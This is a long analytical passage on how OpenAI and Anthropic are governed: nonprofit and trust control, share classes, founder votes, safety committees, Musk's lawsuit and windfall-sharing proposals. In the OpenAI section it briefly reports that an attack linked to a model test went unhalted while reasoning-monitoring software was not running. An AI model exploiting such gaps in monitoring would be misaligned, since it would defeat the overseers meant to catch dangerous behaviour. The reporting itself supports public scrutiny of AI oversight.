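In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while a separate charity would give money to health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

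The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group. In exchange for not objecting, the two states obtained a long list of commitments. The exact terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) include these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them. It has these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N.
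- On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the Group but can attend all its board meetings.
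- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors.
- The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its Class N rights.
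- The Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

| | 2015 charity | 2019 company | 2025 corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | None | Capped | Uncapped |
| Where the mission outranks profit | Everywhere | Everywhere | Safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant |
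| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | Yes | No |

The mission-only rule is the most valuable term, because it forbids the trade-off that directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to make. But its reach is uncertain. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the safety committee's powers.

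The Group's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but this would be hard to do if the Foundation objected. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the Group, employees and other investors held 47%, and the Foundation held the rest. If every share carries one vote, overruling the Foundation would have required 90% of the shares it didn't own, so the other shareholders could not have done it without Microsoft.

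According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's research methods lasts until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's rights to other OpenAI technology no longer exclude AGI. The nonprofit therefore lost its clearest opportunity to build AGI and keep it off the market, although its safety committee could still block a release it considered dangerous.

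### What the Foundation gained and gave up

At closing, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires the price to grow by almost 17% a year. Few large companies sustain this for so long, but a company that invented AGI might do so easily.

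Selling new shares to investors reduces the Foundation's percentage but not its right to appoint directors. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at close to $200 billion. At the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, a 26% stake would have been worth $222 billion, so if the $200 billion figure rests on that valuation, the stake had fallen to about 23%.

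OpenAI argues that its mission needed more capital than it could raise without ordinary shares. The cloud contract alone is worth about 6,600 times what Musk donated, so donations could hardly have paid for it. OpenAI also says the new stake makes the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world, with resources that grow with the business. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California that critics who wanted the state to protect the company's charitable assets had "serious misconceptions" about its plans.

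OpenAI did need capital, but that does not determine how much the nonprofit should have received for giving up the profits above the cap. Investors valued the capped company at $157 billion in October 2024, so the caps had not deterred all of them. SoftBank did, however, make part of a later investment conditional on a restructuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

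OpenAI never disclosed the current caps, so outsiders can't calculate what the nonprofit lost. Suppose the caps together came to $10 trillion, an invented figure, and the nonprofit was due 2% of payments up to that total and everything above it. If OpenAI eventually paid its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old structure, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. At about $13 trillion, it would receive the same amount under either structure. At $100 trillion, it would have received about $90 trillion under the old structure and would receive $26 trillion under the new one. These figures leave out the warrant and later dilution.

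The Foundation is therefore better off unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the case the cap was meant to cover. OpenAI's leaders could reply that $26 trillion would buy a great deal of health care, and that a company without enough capital would never have earned the $100 trillion. A large sum soon may well do more for people now alive than a claim on profits that may never exist. But OpenAI had presented those profits as belonging to humanity, and the new structure gives most of them to shareholders.

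The Foundation has been slow to spend its money. It has promised $25 billion to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI, but has given no date. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain compares this with the 5% a year, about $10 billion, that a private foundation would have to pay out. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so some delay is understandable, but leaders who expect AGI within months have little reason to wait.

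The warrant worries the same critics because it could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. It probably wouldn't affect the timing of any one release much, since the payout depends on the share price in 2040. Until then, though, it gives the people who oversee safety at the company a financial interest in its growth.

### How the safety committee has used its power

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is the best evidence against this claim. He told the court that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no resistance. He didn't explain what the dangers were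 or how long the delays lasted, so the requests may have been minor.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence on the other side. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on those tests. Bad judgment could explain both facts, even if nobody put profit first. OpenAI has not disclosed what it told the committee before the attack, so the committee may not have known about the problem.

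Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. Although the nonprofit can halt any release, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

In June, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise decisions they helped to make. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. By September it had not named the second Foundation-only director, who was due by late October.

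### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he funded into a business for their own benefit, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman removed and the restructuring reversed, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", since Musk runs a rival AI company.

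The outcome depended on when the limitation periods began. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the claims as late, because the dates were a factual dispute for the jury.

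On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk promised to appeal. Other parts of the case are still open, including his antitrust claims, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. When Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, reviewed the case months later, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had also appointed a mediator in July to try to settle the whole dispute. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports an appeal by Musk's company xAI, but in a separate suit over trade secrets.

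The case leaves mostly open who may enforce a charitable promise. A large donor got his claim to trial, so the attorneys general may not be the only people who can try to enforce one. But he lost without a ruling on the merits, and someone who never gave OpenAI money would have a weaker claim. The time limit for suing is also awkward for a promise meant to last for decades. A charity can drift from its purpose in small steps, none of which seems worth a lawsuit. By the time a donor is sure the steps add up to a betrayal, it may be too late to sue over the early ones.

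### The planned share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 and later postponed it. On 4 November, Brockman said the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

A public listing need not weaken the Foundation's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from its special shares. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that those shares and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Even if they did, the directors would see from the share price, within minutes, how much investors disliked a decision to halt a release. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider investors' reactions, but nobody can check whether those reactions influenced their votes.

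### The four tests applied to OpenAI

The attorneys general can punish a breach, and in 2025 they used their influence to make OpenAI abandon its plan to end nonprofit control. Their reasons to act again are weaker than those of the Bank of England's owners, whose own money was at stake. California also has something to lose by being strict. Its agreement with OpenAI credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state, and the first term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. Still, OpenAI would have to win over officials in two states, which is harder than winning over those in one.

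OpenAI's leaders can release themselves from many of their other commitments. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and most of its members also run the Group. California gets three weeks' notice but no explicit veto, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court quickly. The agreement with California is more durable, since OpenAI can end it only with the state's written consent. The promise to assist a rival is less durable because it is in the Charter, which OpenAI must publish but isn't legally bound to follow on this point. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the Group's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

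Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company, and OpenAI has delayed some models and shelved another. The profit cap is a less encouraging example of what the leaders have given up. Like Bostrom's windfall clause, it was easy to accept while enormous profits seemed unlikely, and OpenAI negotiated its removal once they seemed possible. OpenAI did this openly and with the consent of the nonprofit's board, but a promise to share a windfall would probably end the same way if the people who made it could renegotiate it.

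Outsiders can observe little of this. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the commitments in September and could confirm compliance with only five. It presumed that OpenAI was complying with another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. The other seven were in doubt, partly met or not yet due. The details of the warrant, the safety committee's contract and the document that defines the committee's powers are still secret. OpenAI could publish most of these without revealing anything about how its models work.

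## Trust and founder control at Anthropic

Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When he and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, they did not put a charity in charge. Investors own shares in the company, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders divide control of it.

### What the directors owe the public

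Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't rank these. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court will uphold their decision if a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Directors could probably meet that standard whether they released a risky model to keep up with a rival or held it back for a year.

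Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, so many funds and probably some employees could bring a case. Someone who owns no shares could not, even if the company had harmed her, because the directors owe her no duty under these provisions. Delaware's attorney general has a role in protecting the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, but the statute gives the attorney general no similar role here. The shareholders who can sue also have little reason to, since forcing Anthropic to delay a product could lower the value of their shares.

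The legal form is more useful for protecting directors who already want to be careful. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if this hurt shareholders in the near term. Investors who bought shares after reading that would struggle to complain later. Twitter's directors, in Stavros Gadinis's example, had no such protection.

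The protection that comes with being a public benefit corporation can be removed. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company give up that status if its board and a simple majority of the votes approve, unless its charter requires more. If Anthropic's charter doesn't, the founders can supply that majority themselves, and only the board could stop them.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its five classes of shares separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

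| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners and the public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
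| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters | No |

General votes include elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, as well as shareholder proposals.

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are the largest holders of Class N shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts their stakes at close to 11% and nearly 10% of the company, worth about $308 billion together at the offering price. These shares carry no general voting rights, but both companies still have influence because Anthropic trains and runs its models on their computers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google, even if it doesn't use everything it pays for. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so some of them could gain votes later.

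Class E is the most unusual because, according to Mowshowitz, employees receive its votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most influence to those who have promised to give up the most money. That is a reasonable but imperfect way to find people who care about more than the share price, though they all work for the founders.

### The founders' majority

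The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide. The share carries 50.1% of general votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven also has about 1.6% of the votes through Class A shares, so they control roughly 61% when they all agree.

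If the members can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. A tie among the founders would therefore pass the decision to the other shareholders. Six members can tie, and so can seven if somebody abstains.

The founders' majority has no fixed end date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the share for nothing after a further 450 days. So at least five of the seven would normally have to leave, and their special votes would last about another year and a half. The share can also end in other ways, such as if Founder LLC dissolves. With three founders left, two of them might be enough to cast the 50.1%. Mowshowitz expects the arrangement to last until well after Anthropic anticipates the "singularity", the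 point at which AI starts to improve explosively. If he is right, the share will still be in force when the most important decisions are made.

Once the founders' share is gone, Class A shareholders will decide general matters. According to a Reuters story carried by KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of directors, each serving three-year terms. That would slow a hostile investor trying to replace the board.

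Anthropic's first draft, submitted confidentially around 1 June, had no founders' share. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts, found that a later amendment added it. Reuters had seen a version that included the share by 28 September. The founders therefore designed their majority that summer, while preparing to offer the shares to the public.

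Anthropic had good reason to add founder control before its listing. Until then, it could choose its investors, but afterwards anybody with enough money could buy shares and try to abolish the trust by vote. Giving the founders a fixed majority makes that much harder. Adding it before the sale was also fairer, because the buyers knew about it. The Legal 500 contrasts this with Cloudflare, whose founders are in court because they tried to add such control seven years after listing.

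But Anthropic could have protected the trust from investors by giving the 50.1% to the trust. Its leaders might answer that nobody could then have corrected bad trustees, and that the founders know more about AI. These are serious arguments, though one would also expect them from people who wanted to keep control. Anthropic chose to include the founders' share, since its first draft shows that it had considered going public without it.

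### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust's five members would choose a growing part of the company's board and eventually a majority. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it began with the founders' deep commitment to social good and their belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful.

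By the spring of 2024, two of the original five trustees had left: the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND. For at least part of 2026 there were only three trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health, Richard Fontaine works on national security, and Ben Bernanke used to run the US Federal Reserve. None of them made his name in alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. With only three trustees, two may have been enough to choose most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

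Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the founders don't appoint them directly. But outsiders knew few of the other rules in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the charter. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose.

At that time the board had seven seats. Common shareholders elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect four but had filled only three of its seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, resigned in May. Under the charter then in force,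 the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For at least four months, therefore, the trust's appointees were not a majority, and Dario Amodei could have broken a three-to-three tie.

The new structure lets the founders and Class A shareholders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the preferred shareholders' seat had no obvious place in the listed company. The trust's seats may not all follow the same rule, since Mowshowitz calls one of them "trickier" than the others. If the listed company kept a board of seven with four seats for the trust, the trust's majority would depend on the rule for that one seat.

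The terms for overriding the trust matter even more. In 2024, Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on unpublished terms. Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Under the October charter, stockholders could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any way to abolish the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A legal paper described by Fortune (2026) considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but called investors' power to end it by supermajority the key difference.

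According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Overruling the trust is presumably one of the special matters on which Class E shares vote. If so, the power to remove the main check on Anthropic's leaders has moved from outside investors to the leaders and their staff. This protects the trust from investors who only want profit, but makes it more dependent on the people it is supposed to supervise.

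### If the trust wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that the founders want to sell in May, but the trustees think it is dangerous and want to wait until November.

1. The trustees raise the matter with the directors. They can't order a delay, because the trust doesn't manage the company, and they can't dismiss Amodei. Under the October charter, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary product release might not have been one of them, so the trustees could depend on the directors even to learn about the danger.
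2. The board votes. If the trust has filled all its seats and its directors agree, they can tell Amodei to wait, and replace him if he refuses. If a seat is empty and the old rule for ties still applies, he can release the model.
3. If some of the trust's directors side with the founders, the trustees can remove them and elect others. They would need to find people willing to join the board for the purpose of overruling the founders.
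4. The founders can't simply use their 50.1%, because shareholders don't vote on product releases and the Class F share can't remove the trust's directors. They can ask the employees to help them override the trust. While they campaign, the board's decision stands.
5. If that fails, the founders can threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. They would start to lose their special votes only after 90 days. Altman was back at OpenAI within five.

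The trust therefore starts in a strong position if its seats are full and its directors are brave. In the later steps, the outcome depends on the employees. Some would support a delay out of conviction, especially if the directors had shown them evidence of the danger. But a lower share price would hurt them too, and Anthropic would have to keep paying its suppliers. It has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). That is about eleven times its annualized sales in October, which were $81 billion.

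After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. His answer was meant to reassure people who feared losing a successful chief executive overnight, but it is unsettling for anyone relying on the trust to restrain the founders. A board is not much of a check if it can never dismiss the chief executive. Even with that power, it may face the same revolt as OpenAI's board did.

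The founders' voting share is most useful in the opposite case, when the founders want to delay a model and investors object. The investors could complain and sell, which might lower the share price, but they could not elect hostile directors or outvote the founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors the structure could make an unwanted takeover harder. Whether the voting share serves the common good therefore depends on whether the founders are more careful than the investors. In the Pentagon dispute and the restricted release of Mythos, the founders accepted commercial risks that many investors would probably have avoided.

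### The money and the pledges

Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest stock market debut on record. The company also arranged to raise $26 billion from other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that this value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day, then fell to $1.8 trillion by the close.

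Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares for $280 million, or 1.4% of their stake. Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $20 billion at the offering price, or $140 billion in total. If they donate 80% of it, as they have promised, together they will give away around $112 billion and keep about $4 billion each.

The pledge is very generous. It also fits the hopeful argument about satiable values, because somebody with $4 billion can still buy almost anything that's for sale. But the founders have pledged only their money. The Class F share carries no right to profits and its votes don't depend on its holders' wealth, so they could donate every dollar and still have 50.1% of the votes. The pledge is therefore good evidence against greed, but almost no evidence about whether the founders want power or are convinced that they know best.

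Most of the pledged money has not been donated yet. A founder whose values change could decide to keep what he pledged, unless he has signed something that others can enforce. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money that donors have already irrevocably given to charity. If he donated those shares, which were worth about $384 million at the offering price, he gave up their value but can still vote them.

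Anthropic's public benefit fund holds Class N shares, so its stake can't influence shareholder votes while the fund owns them. The company also matches donations, which added about $2 billion to its costs in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm. Matching encourages employees to commit their shares to charity while they are enthusiastic about the mission, which is sensible if people's values tend to fade.

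### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic's leaders call the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the company's prospectus. They have some evidence for this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven have stayed together for five years, and that some of them met more than a decade ago. They also share power, so a founder who became reckless would need three others to agree, whereas Musk dominates SpaceX alone.

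Requiring votes from four of the seven founders is a weaker protection than it sounds, because the founders are so alike. They left the same company for the same reasons, and two are siblings, so Sarah Kreps's worry about echo chambers in Silicon Valley applies to them particularly well. The requirement does nothing to prevent a mistake that all seven would make.

In its filing, Anthropic also defends the provisions for a board without the founders' or the trust's shares, saying they "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission got control of the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the rules about the public benefit purpose, though only shareholders can enforce those rules.

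HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei said having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Money does make some restraint easier. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing, so it could survive a long delay that would bankrupt a smaller company. But the listing also brings the investor pressure that Roberto Tallarita expects. The founders can outvote unhappy shareholders, but they can't stop the share price from falling or keep employees from following it.

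Mowshowitz is more critical of what Anthropic told investors. In his reading of the prospectus, the company plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and mentions existential risk only briefly. He also thinks the prospectus shows that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and that it won't slow down alone. These are his interpretations, and a company selling shares has reasons to sound normal. Still, investors who later oppose a costly pause can quote the growth plan, and Anthropic can quote its warnings.

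### Earlier companies with a mission

Several public benefit corporations went public before Anthropic, starting with Laureate Education, which runs universities, in 2017. The insurer Lemonade and the egg producer Vital Farms followed in 2020. Their experience is of limited use here because none of them has had to decide whether to withhold a product worth tens of billions of dollars. An egg producer can charge more for treating its hens well, so its purpose and its profits mostly align.

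Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is a better example in favor of founder control. When it went public in 2015, it had a certification for social responsibility, but its founders had no special voting rights. In 2017 activist investors pushed for higher profits, the board replaced the chief executive, and Etsy gave up the certification because keeping it would have required becoming a public benefit corporation.

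Google relied on founder control when it went public in 2004. Its founders told investors in the prospectus that it was "not a conventional company", gave themselves shares with ten votes each, and planned to put about 1% of Google's equity and profits into a foundation. Anthropic's founders have pledged much more, roughly 7% of their company. Their votes are also supposed to end after most of them leave, whereas Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up running Google's parent company in 2019 and kept about half of its votes. Those votes kept investors from taking over, but Google still deleted its promise to stay out of weapons work in 2025, when Page and Brin could have outvoted almost everyone else.

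### The four tests applied to Anthropic

The trust is the only outside body with a clear power to punish Anthropic's leaders for breaking their promise. Its members have no financial stake, so they can't profit from a high share price, but they also lose nothing personally if they stay silent, whereas the owners of the Bank of England would have gone unpaid. The directors the trustees choose may have a financial stake. Hastings has a small holding of Anthropic's shares, and Liddell, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, planned to buy about $3 million worth in the offering. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide about safety, while Anthropic's directors have a general duty to balance those interests against the others.

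Anthropic has a weaker check than OpenAI on its leaders' ability to abandon their promise. OpenAI needs California's written consent to end its agreement with the state. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders can override the trust with only their own employees' support. They needed even fewer people's support to withdraw the company's pledge to pause, because the pledge was company policy.

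The founders have given up more than most executives. They refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk, restricted their best model for months, and promised most of their fortunes to charity. These were sacrifices of money, and the founders have not given up control to a comparable degree. In 2026, as the company's value rose, they acquired a majority of its general votes.

A listed company is easier to observe than a private one. Anthropic has to publish its accounts every quarter, and US regulators can punish it for misleading investors, so outsiders already know more about its voting rules than about OpenAI's profit caps. But Delaware law requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, addressed to shareholders. The trust had no duty to make public filings of its own when loops wrote about it in October. If the trustees objected to a release and the board went ahead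 anyway, the public might not find out unless a trustee resigned and said why.

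## Safeguards that do not depend on the leaders' character

The internal checks at both companies rely partly on the people they are meant to restrain. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could give up its special shares, and most of them also help run the company. NPR reports that Anthropic's seven founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders joined them. Other proposals would constrain leaders from outside, through contracts, wide ownership, inspection, law or the design of the AI systems.

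### The Windfall Clause

Bostrom's windfall clause had a single high profit threshold. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a contract with a schedule of donation rates. A company that signs the contract promises to donate part of any extreme profits to benefit humanity, at a rate that depends on how large those profits are relative to world economic output.

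| Profit as a share of world output | Rate donated on profit within this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

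The 1% bracket is meant to make companies pay small amounts as they approach a windfall, so that outsiders can see whether they pay and whether the arrangement works. Schelling's instalments serve the same purpose. A company could owe the first payments without having a superintelligence. Saudi Aramco's record profit of about $161 billion in 2022 was roughly 0.16% of world output, so it would have owed around $600 million under this schedule.

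Signing the windfall clause was cheap for companies in 2019. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in the example by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If the chance were 10% and the payments began in ten years, the expected cost would be around $200 billion at the same discount rate. Directors would also find it harder to defend signing late, because US courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the directors approve it. The paper compares the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion. A company close to a windfall couldn't defend signing in this way, although the directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom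 to be generous.

No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, and OpenAI has removed it.

One obstacle is that investors may prefer companies that haven't signed the clause. If the donation were not tax-deductible, a project in the top bracket that earns 20% before tax would earn only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation. Exempting later investors would help the company raise money but would also let it dilute its promise. If the original shares shrank to 1% of the total, the clause would cover only 1% of the profits.

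Enforcement is a harder problem. The company could use accounting tricks to make its profits look smaller, though careful drafting might prevent some of these. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably can't by itself stop a company that deliberately breaks it. If the company in the example thought it had a 50% chance of avoiding payment, the penalty would have to be nearly $1 trillion a year to deter it. A $5 trillion profit is about what the US government collected in revenue in 2025, so the company could outspend any charity that sued it. The promise would be stronger if the company gave an independent trustee shares in advance that carried the right to the money. The trustee would then be defending property it already owned, although it would still need a court that the company obeyed.

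Taxing the profits is an obvious alternative to a profit-sharing clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but a clause needs the consent of only one company, and it can send money abroad, which national taxes mostly don't. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that taxes may be insufficient if a few AI companies earn monopoly profits. Under either a tax or a clause, a company could share the money and still keep its power.

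### Open Global Investment

In a 2025 paper, Bostrom proposed spreading ownership before the profits arrive. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host country would still regulate and tax the companies, but stronger legal protections would make it harder for its government to seize foreigners' shares. Bostrom compares this model with a secret national project and an international laboratory, and thinks its main advantage is that it relies on existing companies, courts and stock markets, so countries could adopt it quickly.

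Shareholders would enforce the arrangement by voting and suing, but the power of their votes depends on the voting rules. Foreigners can now buy Anthropic's shares, for example, but the founders hold 50.1% of general votes. Open investment in a company like that lets more people share the profits but leaves the founders in control.

It doesn't spread the profits evenly either. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth. If they owned 2% of Anthropic at its peak value of $2 trillion, each person's stake would be worth about $10. Governments could buy shares for citizens who can't afford them, though those citizens would then depend on their government to pass on the gains.

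The model also rewards founders and early investors. One critic objects that these people made the future more dangerous, and that the model would legitimise their owning or influencing an outsized part of it. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he didn't want to add to existential risk. Bostrom replied that rewards elsewhere in the economy have little to do with a person's effect on existential risk. He thinks there should be a presumption against retroactively taking property from people who invested their time or money under the existing rules. Those who disapprove of the founders can praise them less, and governments can tax them more, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion.

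That reply is reasonable about money, although the tax in his example would be very light. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion in shares would owe nothing until the company was worth roughly $75 trillion. The reply is less convincing about influence, because a founder can pay a large tax and keep all his votes. Someone else in the discussion suggested that the largest owners sign a contract to give up some of their power, which would take effect only if the others signed too. Owners would then at least be unable to use the excuse that their rivals would keep such power.

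### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman soon matched the promise. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would also pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

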